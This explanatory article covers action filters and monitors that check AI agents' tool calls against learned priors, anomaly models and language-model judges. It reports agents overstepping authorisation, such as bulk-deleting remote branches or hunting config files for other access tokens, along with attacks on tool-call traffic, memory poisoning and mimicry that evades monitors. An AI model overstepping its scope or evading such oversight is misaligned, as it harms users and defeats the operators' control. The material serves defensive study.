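# Prior-based action filters: blocking implausible or unsafe actions in AI agents

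## What an action filter does and what a prior is

An action filter checks an AI agent's proposed actions before they take effect, and allows, blocks or replaces them. Control engineers have long used such filters on robots and vehicles, and developers now also put them around language models that run commands, edit files and spend money on a user's behalf. A filter can judge an action against a prior over behaviour, which is a probability model, learned from data or fixed in advance, of what a sensible or trusted agent would do in the same situation. Other filters rely on a model of the environment, written rules, or the output of a second language model.

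### The agent's loop and the filter's place in it

An agent repeatedly observes its situation, proposes an action and acts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a tool call, which is a request to run a command, edit a file or use a service, or a final message, which ends the cycle. The program executes each tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

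The model only produces text, and nothing changes on the user's machine until the surrounding program carries out the call. A filter goes between these two steps.

Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, formally define a filter that takes the history so far and a proposed action, and runs a set of yes-or-no checks on the pair. If every check passes, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter outputs a refusal and nothing executes. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of listing files at a given step, a 20% chance of editing one and a 10% chance of deleting one, and the filter blocks deletion. The filtered agent lists files 70% of the time, edits 20% and does nothing in the remaining 10%. A designer could instead draw new proposals until one passes, which would raise listing to about 78% and editing to 22%. Dinu and Zeba treat this resampling as a different policy, and it is undefined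 when the agent gives acceptable actions zero probability.

An action filter, as defined here, cannot stop effects that bypass it. Dinu and Zeba therefore assume that the filter checks every effect before it happens, and that nothing relevant changes between the check and the action. These assumptions are hard to meet. Codex, for example, has a related safeguard, a sandbox that restricts which files and networks a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool Codex supplies. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

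Refusing to act can also be unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that declines to steer a car speeding toward an obstacle. Their filter has a monitor, which scores whether a candidate action keeps the system safe, and a fallback policy, which supplies a recovery action when the score is bad. An intervention rule switches between the agent and the fallback. For tool calls, the filter can make a smaller change. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) includes a verdict that removes the offending content from a call and lets the rest proceed. *AgentTrust* (2026) adds two outcomes between allowing and blocking an action: executing it with a warning to the operator, and suspending it until a person decides.

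### Valid, usual, harmful, authorised

The question "Should this action go ahead?" can mean at least four things, and a filter built for one may be useless for the others.

An action filter can check whether an action is *valid*. A call may be invalid because, for example, it names a tool that does not exist or leaves out a required argument. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) describes a layer that checks calls against tool schemas (the formal descriptions of what each tool accepts), lists of admissible actions and limits on arguments. The layer then either executes the call or returns a message explaining why it was blocked.

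An action filter can check whether an action is *usual*, a kind of check with a long history in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes anomaly detection as treating everything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. This approach could catch new attacks and abuses that are hard to write rules for. Its known weakness is that an attacker may gradually train the system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary.

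Whether an action is *harmful* depends on its consequences, and even an ordinary action can have bad ones. An action is *authorised* if it falls within the authorisation scope, which is the set of actions and targets the user has permitted.

A small example shows how the four differ. A developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Local branches are on the developer's own machine, while remote ones are on a server that colleagues share. Once a branch has been merged, its changes also exist in the main line, so little is lost by deleting it. The agent might propose any of the following actions, and the answers are those expected in a typical project.

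| Proposed action | Valid? | Usual? | Harmful? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all branches | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete a local branch that does not exist | No | No | No | Yes |
| Save a backup of every branch to a file | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Delete merged local branches | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Probably |
| Delete remote branches that match a name pattern | Yes | Fairly | Possibly | No |

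The deletion by pattern may remove a colleague's unmerged work, but a model of past behaviour might not flag it, because its syntax is valid and maintainers often prune shared branches this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the filter in the company's coding agent, takes this case from an internal log of incidents. Anthropic's reasons for blocking it are that the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Few agents would think to make the backup, so a filter that blocks rare actions would stop it even though it is the most careful action in the table.

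Under Anthropic's criteria, the user must have authorised an action; it is not enough for the action to be related to the user's goal. "Clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise a batch delete, and even the merged local branches could fall outside the scope, which is why the table includes "probably". Authorisation is also a separate matter from harm. In another incident from the same log, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The search itself destroyed nothing, but those tokens might have belonged to a different task.

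In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested whether plausible actions are also acceptable, using agents that operate a desktop computer. A filter in their benchmark receives the user's instruction, the current screen and a candidate action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. For one part of the benchmark, they interrupted real tasks and had a language model invent a new task that someone could plausibly start from that screen, along with its first action. Human annotators then judged 112 of these actions against the original instruction and labelled 93 unrelated, 19 unsafe and none allowed. Because the new tasks were invented, these counts don't measure how often agents stray. But they do show that a prior based only on the screen, without the user's instruction, would allow many actions that it should block.

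A filter can still misjudge actions even when it has the user's instruction. In one OSGuard task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the quickest way to do this also deletes other browsing records. The best of the four filters tested labelled 79.9% of all actions correctly, but only half of the actions in tasks with hidden hazards like this one.

### Learned and fixed priors

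A prior over behaviour gives every action *a* in every situation *s* a probability, written π₀(*a* | *s*). For example, a delete command is likely after the user asks "remove the branch called test" and unlikely after "explain this function".

*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a robotics paper, notes that a prior can be fixed or learned. The simplest fixed prior is the uniform distribution, which gives every action the same probability. It would be useless as a filter because no probability threshold could separate a command that lists files from one that deletes them. An engineer could write a more informative prior by hand, for instance by giving most of the probability to read-only commands.

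To learn a prior, one fits a model to records of behaviour. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) does this by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model's parameters until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. Such a model imitates whoever produced the data, including their mistakes. It discourages actions that never appear in the records, which makes it attractive for safety, but the paper points out that it can also stop an agent from improving on the recorded behaviour. The paper's remedy is a second prior that gives more weight to recorded actions that worked well for the current task.

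The *trusted policy* is the behaviour that a prior is meant to capture, often that of human demonstrators. The *base policy* is the model used as the prior, and it usually imitates the trusted policy imperfectly. It may assign a low probability to an action because the action is dangerous or only because the data contained nothing like it, and the probability alone does not distinguish the two cases.

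### Hard blocks and soft penalties

A prior can influence an agent in two ways. A hard block forbids an action, for example whenever its probability under the prior falls below some threshold. A soft penalty discourages improbable actions but still allows the agent to take them.

The usual soft form, as in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trains the agent to maximise its reward minus the KL divergence between its own policy π and the prior π₀. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions the agent takes, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The best policy under such an objective has a simple form, which *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls prior-weighted:

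π(*a* | *s*) ∝ π₀(*a* | *s*) · exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / α)

*Q* is the long-run value the agent expects from the action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 1 and the prior assigns listing branches a probability a thousand times higher than deleting them. If the agent expects deletion to be worth 7 units more than listing, the exponential multiplies deletion's odds by about 1,097, making deletion more likely. A large enough expected reward can always outweigh the prior, unless the prior assigns the action a probability of exactly zero.

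Penalties on measured safety costs work the same way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) works through the choices of a drone that relays network traffic. Flying to a congested spot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a safety-cost advantage of 1.4, meaning that its safety cost is higher than the average action's. With a penalty weight of 4, the flight scores 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4, below the 2.0 for hovering. With a weight of 1, it scores 3.8 against 2.6 for hovering, so the agent would choose it. The hard safety check in Bista's example rejects the flight at any weight. Bista warns readers not to confuse the penalty with the hard check, because an agent can break its constraints while training is still adjusting the weight.

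Designers can combine soft penalties with hard constraints. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) penalises unsafe behaviour in the training objective, and also defines a set of admissible actions at run time and replaces any proposed action outside it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a filter can enforce hard constraints only when some available action satisfies them all. Near the edge of the safe region, there may be no such action. Engineers then often allow small violations but penalise them, which turns the hard constraint into a soft one.

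### Miss rate, false-block rate and rare harms

A filter's *miss rate* is the share of bad actions that it allows, and its *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Security papers usually call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.

Neither number gives the chance that a particular block was right, because that also depends on how common bad actions are. Take 10,000 proposed actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-block rate. It stops 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It also stops 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. Of roughly 109 blocks, 9 are correct, which is about 8%. In general, with *b* for the share of harmful actions, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate:

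share of blocks that are correct = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Catching all ten harmful actions would raise the figure only to 9%, while cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Axelsson found the same pattern in intrusion alarms, using an imagined site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

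Test sets tend to hide the problem of false alerts because they contain a high share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. Their own detector ranks a random hijacked session above a random clean one 88% of the time, but with hijacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It reads finished sessions, so it doesn't prevent attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter. *StepShield* (2026) reports a language-model judge that catches 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a 5.6% false-positive rate. At those rates, about 60% of alerts are correct when 8.1% of cases are rogue, as in its test set, but less than 2% would be correct if one case in a thousand were rogue.

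How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, whereas a false block in Anthropic's system usually just makes the agent retry once. If retries take little time and compute, a filter may still be worth having even when most of its blocks are wrong.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on its employees' own tool calls. If each of 200 checked calls carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. The real chance is probably lower, because a filter that misjudges a command once will probably misjudge it again, which concentrates false blocks in fewer tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block of any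 kind, right or wrong. At 0.4% per call, false blocks alone would produce that figure if each session had just 26 checked calls.

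## Blocking actions that past behaviour makes improbable

The simplest filter with a learned prior blocks actions that the recorded agent rarely took. A designer fits a prior, *G*(*a* | *s*), to records of behaviour and removes the actions whose probability is too low in the current situation. The agent then chooses freely among the rest. The designer doesn't have to specify which actions are dangerous, and the records often exist already. The approach works best where improbable actions are mostly impossible or pointless. It works much less well for preventing harm, because many harmful actions are common and some of the safest actions are rare.

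### A cut-off on relative probability

The best-known version of this filter comes from research on learning rather than safety. In batch reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. It estimates a long-run value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action, including actions that are not in the records. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) showed that the estimates for unrecorded actions can be very wrong, and that an agent which always picks the highest value tends to pick overestimates. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but a batch agent never gets that correction. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot from the same data, which one of them generated as it learned. That agent did far better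 in every trial.

Their remedy was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps the agent to actions resembling those in the records. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, then gave a simpler version for agents that choose from a list. The agent takes the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) among those that satisfy

*G*(*a* | *s*) / max *G*(*a*′ | *s*) > τ

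The maximum runs over all actions *a*′, so the ratio compares each action with the likeliest one in that situation. The filter drops every action whose ratio is at or below the threshold τ. With τ at 0, anything with a non-zero probability passes, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. With τ at 1, it becomes imitation, and the agent simply does what the records make likeliest. (Read literally, the rule would leave nothing at 1, since the likeliest action has a ratio of exactly 1. Imitation is what the agent does as τ gets close to 1.)

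Dividing by the largest probability ensures that at least one action passes when τ is below 1. Suppose ten actions are equally likely, at 0.1 each. A relative threshold of 0.3 allows all ten, whereas an absolute threshold of 0.3 blocks them all. In *Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2023) used an absolute threshold for a robot and had to assume that at least one action passes in every state.

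In 2019, Fujimoto and Conti's team tested BCQ with the relative rule on nine Atari games, setting τ to 0.3. A partly trained agent played each game for ten million steps with random moves mixed in, and every method learned only from that record. BCQ beat all the other methods in all nine games, but on most of them it only matched the recorded agent playing without the random moves. The team described this as closer to "robust imitation" than to real batch learning.

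A simple calculation suggests why. If a game has 18 possible moves and the agent moves at random one time in five, the randomness gives each move a probability of 0.2/18, or about 0.011. The agent's preferred move has a total probability of about 0.81. The ratio between these is 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.3, so a well-fitted filter removes nearly all the random moves. It doesn't remove the agent's habitual mistakes, because those are the moves the agent prefers.

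A softer use of the same prior, penalising KL divergence from it, performed worse in that comparison. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) had reported better results with this penalty than with its own discrete BCQ, which sampled from the prior and had no threshold. On Atari, the penalised agent often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates diverged.

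Armengol Urpí and colleagues also found that a hard cut-off worked better than a soft one. Their simulated robot had to move a block around a desk with drawers and a sliding cabinet door. The harder set of tasks took an expert planner 23 steps on average. They fitted the prior to 10,000 recorded steps of undirected play. When the robot was in the middle of its workspace, the prior let it reach for the door or a drawer but ruled out grasping and sliding, which would have been futile from there. The filtered robot attempted far fewer infeasible actions than the alternatives and learned the hard tasks fastest. A version that only favoured probable actions learned more slowly, though the team noted that it might recover better from play data that suited the task badly, since a hard block permanently removes any needed action it rules out.

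In this setting, low probability is a good sign that an action won't work, because a person or script playing with a desk rarely tries to grasp a handle from across the room. The filter saves time by skipping such attempts. This doesn't establish that low probability is also a sign of danger.

### Improbable and harmful are different properties

A hypothetical warehouse vehicle has a prior that its designers fitted to months of human driving. As the vehicle approaches a crossing, a stack of pallets starts to topple into its lane. The filter uses a threshold of 0.3.

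| Action | Probability | Ratio to likeliest | Filter's verdict | Acceptable here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on at normal speed | 0.60 | 1.00 | Allow | No |
| Cut the corner across the pedestrian walkway | 0.30 | 0.50 | Allow | No |
| Slow down and sound the horn | 0.08 | 0.13 | Block | Perhaps |
| Emergency stop | 0.02 | 0.03 | Block | Yes |

The filter wrongly blocks the emergency stop because it is rare, and wrongly allows the shortcut across the walkway because many drivers have the bad habit of taking it. If the vehicle's value estimates favour fast deliveries, it may well take the shortcut.

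Changing the threshold τ does not help. The filter allows the emergency stop only when τ is below about 0.033, which also allows every other action. It blocks the shortcut only when τ is at least 0.5, which leaves driving on as the only option. A threshold blocks the least probable actions, so it can separate good actions from bad ones only if every bad action is less probable than every good one. The two errors in the branch-cleaning example, where a prior might allow a bulk deletion and block a careful backup, have the same cause.

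One reply is that *G* depends on the situation, so a good model would give the emergency stop a high probability when pallets are falling, even if drivers hardly ever stop that way otherwise. This is true if the records contain enough examples of falling pallets and the model can recognise them. But emergencies are rare, so the records will usually have the fewest examples of the situations where an unusual action matters most.

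More data would gradually reduce that error but would not remove the shortcut. If drivers cut the corner 30% of the time, a larger set of records will only make the estimate of 30% more precise. To remove the habit, someone has to take the bad trips out of the records or collect new ones from drivers who behave better. That may be worth doing, but the filter's safety then comes from a person's judgement about which behaviour to trust, and the probability model only reproduces that judgement.

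### Language models as priors over commands

An agent that acts by writing text has no short list of actions to score. The adventure game *Zork I* recognises 697 words, which allow more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them nonsense. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) used a language model to narrow these to 30 candidates.

CALM is GPT-2, an early and by today's standards tiny language model, trained on 426 transcripts of people playing text games together. The transcripts gave about 224,000 examples, each pairing a situation with the command that a player typed. At each step of a new game, CALM lists 30 commands with high probability. A second network, trained on the game's score, picks one, and the agent cannot use any command outside the list. In a *Zork I* room with a nailed-up door, the list included "move rug", which uncovers a trapdoor.

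On 28 games that were not in the training transcripts, the agent averaged 9.4% of the maximum score. The best earlier agent that worked without special help from the game software used handwritten rules and averaged 5.6%. An agent that chose at random from CALM's list scored only 1.8%, so the prior narrows the search but is not enough on its own to play well.

The average fell to 5.6% with a list of 10 commands, compared with 9.6% for 20 and 9.2% for 40. According to Yao and colleagues, the top 10 were mostly stock phrases such as "east", and the more complicated commands came further down. The shortest list therefore left out some actions the agent needed.

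Even a list of 30 commands may have left out important ones. The team calculated that the average would have been 14.7% if the agent had learned to repeat its best score in each game, so learning was a large part of the bottleneck, but that calculation cannot show what the list left out. The scores of two other agents give a hint. The game software gave those agents a list of the commands that would have an effect, and they averaged 10.8% and 13.0%. CALM beat them in *Inhumane*, with 25.7 points against 3.0 and 0.7, but it scored none of the 70 points in *Pentari*, where they scored 50.7 and 27.2. The team guessed that the other agents won games like *Pentari* because the prior leaves out commands like "throw egg at sword", which work but which no human player would type.

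A probability threshold also penalises longer actions when an agent writes them as text. A language model assigns a command the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that it writes one at a time. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token command gets 0.51 and a twelve-token command gets 0.07. The ratio between them is 0.13, so a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio would block the longer command only because of its length. Different spellings of the same command also split its probability. Applying the threshold to each token separately, as min-p sampling does, avoids the length penalty, but the filter then tests word fragments rather than whole actions.

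### Permitting only what recorded traces certify

A filter can also learn from records without using frequency. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, studied planners that must never attempt an action that fails. Their example is a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body, where the robots may not get a chance to try another plan if the first one fails.

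In their setting, a situation is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold for it to work, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Nobody tells the planner what these are. It has only recordings of plans that succeeded. For each action, it collects all the situations in which someone took that action and keeps the facts that they have in common:

learned preconditions of *a* = intersection of all recorded situations in which *a* was taken

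An action's true preconditions must have held every time it was taken, so this intersection contains all of them, though it may also include facts that don't matter. Stern and Juba proved that any action the learned model permits will be possible and will change the situation exactly as the model predicts.

Suppose a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there, drives to C and unloads. From this recording, the planner infers that driving from A to B requires the package to be at B, because it was there at the time. If a second recording shows the same drive with the package elsewhere, the planner drops that unnecessary condition. Each new recording can only loosen the conditions on an action the planner has already learned.

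The cost of this caution is that the planner may find no plan when one exists. With no recordings it permits nothing. Stern and Juba worked out how many recordings are enough:

*m* ≥ (2 ln *d*) · |*A*| / ε · (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / δ))

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, |*X*| the number of variables that describe a situation, and *d* the largest number of values that a variable can take. With that many recordings, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the planner will fail on no more than a share ε of new problems from the same source. The truck's world has 12 actions (six drives, three pick-ups and three unloadings) and two variables with at most four values each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,600 recordings. This is a worst-case upper limit, and far fewer would probably be enough in such a small world.

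The number grows in proportion to the number of variables, which is slow growth for such problems. But the proof also requires that the recordings show the complete situation and that actions have fixed effects. For an agent working on a large company's files, a complete description would be enormous, and much of it would be invisible to the agent.

In the warehouse, this method would handle the emergency stop better than a probability threshold does. One recording of a stop is enough to permit it wherever the same facts hold, however rarely drivers do it. One recording is also enough to permit the shortcut across the walkway. The theorem counts the shortcut as safe because "safe" there means that the action will not fail, and cutting across the walkway worked every time.

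### Sequences of system calls

A filter that checks one action at a time misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. Reading a private file and sending an email are both ordinary, but doing one after the other can leak the file's contents. Computer security researchers faced a similar problem with programs and addressed it by modelling short sequences of actions.

A program asks the operating system for services through system calls, such as "open" and "read". Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded these calls while a program ran normally and noted which calls followed which within a short window. Take their example of a normal run:

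open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a window that looks three calls ahead, the first "open" yields three entries: "read" may come one place after it, and "mmap" may come two or three places after it. The window then slides by one call and the process repeats. To check a new run, the monitor counts the pairs that are not in the database. If the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap", four pairs are new, including "open" directly followed by "open". A run of this length has 18 pairs, so the mismatch is 4/18, or 22%.

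The team built a database for sendmail, a widely used mail program, from 112 test messages that produced over 1.5 million system calls. The database had only about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. The team then ran attacks and other abnormal events and measured the share of mismatches. These are the results for windows of 11 calls. The last attack was on the printing program lpr, which had its own database.

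| Event | Kind | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Appending a message to a protected file | Successful attack | 5.2% |
| Overflowing a buffer through the system log | Successful attack | 1.7–5.3% |
| Writing a file through the "decode" mail alias | Successful attack | 0.3% |
| Script sm5x | Failed attack | 2.7% |
| Script sm565a | Failed attack | 0.6% |
| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other | Configuration error | 2.3% |
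| Overwriting a file through the print queue | Successful attack | 2.2% |

The forwarding loop can slow machines down, but it involved no attacker or break-in. It still scored more than seven times as high for strangeness as the "decode" attack, which let an outsider write files on the machine. Any cut-off low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged the loop. Even with real programs and working attacks, the ranking by strangeness did not match the ranking by harm.

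Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that the method would also miss other intrusions. It ignores the arguments of each call, so opening a harmless file and opening a password file look the same. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password produces ordinary sequences. The experiment could not show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on a busy mail server, because the team kept adding mismatches from normal messages to the database until none remained. Later critics complained of high false-alarm rates and of mimicry attacks, in which the intruder arranges an attack to resemble normal sequences.

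### Sequences of tool calls

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) treats an agent's log of tool calls as the counterpart of a program's system-call trace. It also describes a "behavioural firewall" by Dang (2026) that learns a probabilistic map of permitted tool-call sequences and enforces it.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a monitor of this kind that also considers what the calls contain. One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the symptoms, analyses the description, and then queries one or more departments. From records of normal runs, the monitor works out which tools come before others and which can come in either order, such as the orthopaedics and psychiatry queries for a patient with ankle pain and anxiety. The monitor then splits each run into small units, such as "look up symptoms,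 analyse, query orthopaedics". A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics.

A new run has to pass two checks. The monitor flags the run if it contains a unit that never occurred in the records. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether their conditions hold. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run would pass the first check and fail the second. The second check addresses a limitation of the method used by Forrest's team, which ignored arguments.

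The team tested the monitor on the hospital agent and on one that files purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. Half of the abnormal runs had new sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alerts that are right. The best score was 0.965 for the hospital agent, using DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, and 0.936 for the purchasing agent, using GPT-OSS-120B. When the same models judged the runs without the learned rules, they scored 0.850 and 0.648. Without splitting runs into units, GPT-OSS-120B's score for the hospital agent dropped from 0.948 to 0.499. Removing the conditions lowered it only to 0.892.

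The best hospital result implies that the monitor flagged about 3% of normal runs, so if 2% of runs were abnormal, most of its alerts would be false. Liu and colleagues also tested the monitor at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. Security staff tampered with the agent's runs, in one case by making it write its report before verifying anything. The monitor caught 132 of the 140 changes.

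All three agents follow set workflows, which is the best case for a model of past sequences. A general coding agent may need a new order of steps for every bug. The experiments tested only tasks that appeared in the records.

These monitors flag runs for investigation. *Agent-Sentry* (Psounis, 2026) describes a system that instead blocks actions while the agent is running. A first layer classifies an action by the pattern of tool calls and the flow of data between them. A second layer checks whether the arguments have occurred before and come from trusted sources. A language model decides the few cases that remain unclear, so a rare but sensible action has some chance of getting through.

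### Unfamiliar tasks and tools

A model of past behaviour is useful only if it still works when the agent does something new. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much detection performance depends on familiar tasks. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, output, or both. The sessions covered 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching the web.

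Zavrak compared metadata (the tool's name, the length of its response and a numerical fingerprint of its arguments) with content (the text of the arguments and responses, converted into vectors that represent its meaning). The comparison used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information | Tasks shared between training and test | New tasks in the test |
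|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Detectors that used metadata scored well mostly because they recognised the tasks. Each task uses its own set of tools, and a detector can learn which sets went with attacks in the training data. Scores fell much less on new tasks when detectors used content, and a simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975 on those tasks. At its working threshold, that method caught 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of normal sessions. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no method scored above 0.784.

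Some of the content score may come from a detector learning one language model's writing style. That model produced all the attacked sessions in the main dataset, while eight models produced the normal ones. Zavrak ruled out this explanation for metadata but not for content.

The results for each type of attack matter more for an action filter. A neural network in the study caught 87% of attacks that altered both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of those that altered inputs alone. Swapping one file path for another barely changes the text, and the new path may look as normal as the old one. Yet many tool calls are harmful because they act on the wrong target, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder.

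These detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal sessions, an advantage that a pure prior lacks. Zavrak also tested whether training a network on normal sessions first would help. On the main dataset it did not. With all the labels, the network scored 0.939 with the extra stage and 0.944 without it, and with a tenth of the labels it scored 0.686 with the stage and 0.800 without. Results on two other datasets were similar, and the largest gain on any of the three was about 0.02, with only 1% of the labels. The test covered one training method, so it isn't conclusive, but learning normal behaviour first added almost nothing to what the network learned from examples of attacks.

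New tools cause more problems than new tasks do. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in five fields such as banking and medicine, and then varied the share of test tool calls that used familiar tools. When that share fell below about 50%, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so the detector that did best on familiar tools was no longer the best choice. A new tool gave some detectors an input they had never been trained on, which made their output nearly arbitrary. Hiding tool names at random during training largely removed the reversal.

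They then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tools, attacks and agents. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. One of these designs reached 0.996 when the team both trained and tested it on AgentDojo. Within each benchmark, surface features such as fixed phrases in the attacks were enough to tell the two classes apart, but these features do not transfer to another benchmark. The attackers in these tests also did not try to hide. Of the eleven published evaluations that the team audited, only one included attackers who adapt to the detector, although mimicry was a known weakness of system-call monitoring.

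One monitor in the comparison, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to read the user's request and the record of tool calls, and to judge whether the newest call serves some purpose other than the user's. It scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with no training on either benchmark. Because it compares the action with the user's request rather than with past behaviour, an unfamiliar tool is less of an obstacle. But with the openly available model the team used, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false if 2% of sessions were under attack.

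## Keeping an optimising agent close to a trusted policy

Even after improbable actions are removed, an agent can still favour actions whose value it overestimates. Suppose an assistant compares 10,000 equally likely plans and estimates their value accurately, except for one harmful plan that it mistakenly rates far above the rest. Choosing at random would select the harmful plan once in 10,000 tries on average, but an assistant that always chooses the highest-rated plan would select it every time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit how much optimisation can raise an action's probability above its level in the base policy.

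### Choosing at random from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed a limit of this kind called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and keeps the top fraction *q*, such as a few per cent, measured by probability under the base policy. It then picks an action from this fraction at random, in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. It copies the base policy when *q* = 1 and becomes a maximiser as *q* approaches 0, though only over actions that the base policy might take.

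The safety guarantee follows from how this changes the probabilities. Actions in the best fraction become 1/*q* times as likely as before, and all others get a probability of zero. No action's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/*q*, and for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) · expected cost of the base policy

Suppose human operators would cause some disaster in one decision out of a million. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer causes it in at most one decision out of 10,000, even if the disaster has the highest expected utility of all the options. Nobody has to define the disaster in advance. MIRI notes that quantilization is also optimal among strategies that keep to this bound, because it raises the best actions' probabilities as far as the bound allows. Lowering *q* increases optimisation but always weakens the guarantee. If *q*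 is one in a million, the bound allows the disaster in every decision.

The guarantee depends on the base policy being very safe already. If the operators cause the disaster once in 50 decisions, a bound of 100 times that rate is no bound at all. It also assumes that the errors in the utility function are hidden costs and not hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens without that assumption. Let an action's true value be its explicit reward plus a hidden reward that is never above *c*, and suppose that the hidden reward averages at least −*k* over the demonstrations. Then

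true value ≥ explicit reward − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*

where both sides are averages for the quantilizer. With *k* = 0.02, *q* = 0.1 and no hidden benefits, the hidden loss is at most 0.2. If ordinary actions can have hidden benefits of up to 1, the possible loss rises to 9.2. The demonstrations might look fine on average only because benefits in the lower 90% offset large costs in the top 10%, and the quantilizer keeps only the top 10%. Carey also proved that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

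The bound also covers only a single choice, and MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an agent quantilizes each of three steps separately with *q* = 0.01, and a harm requires one particular combination of steps. Each step can multiply the probability of that combination by 100, so it can become a million times more likely. Quantilizing the whole plan once would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but the agent would then have to sample and compare complete plans, including its response to everything it might observe.

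In simple cases, an agent can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many actions from the base policy, scoring them and picking one at random from the best 1%. A common variant, best-of-*n* sampling, draws *n* candidates and takes the best, which makes any action at most *n* times as likely as it was under the base policy. Sampling takes a lot of compute when good plans are rare, because finding a one-in-a-billion plan takes about a billion samples. In the comments on an essay about risk-averse AIs by the research organisation Forethought, someone replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

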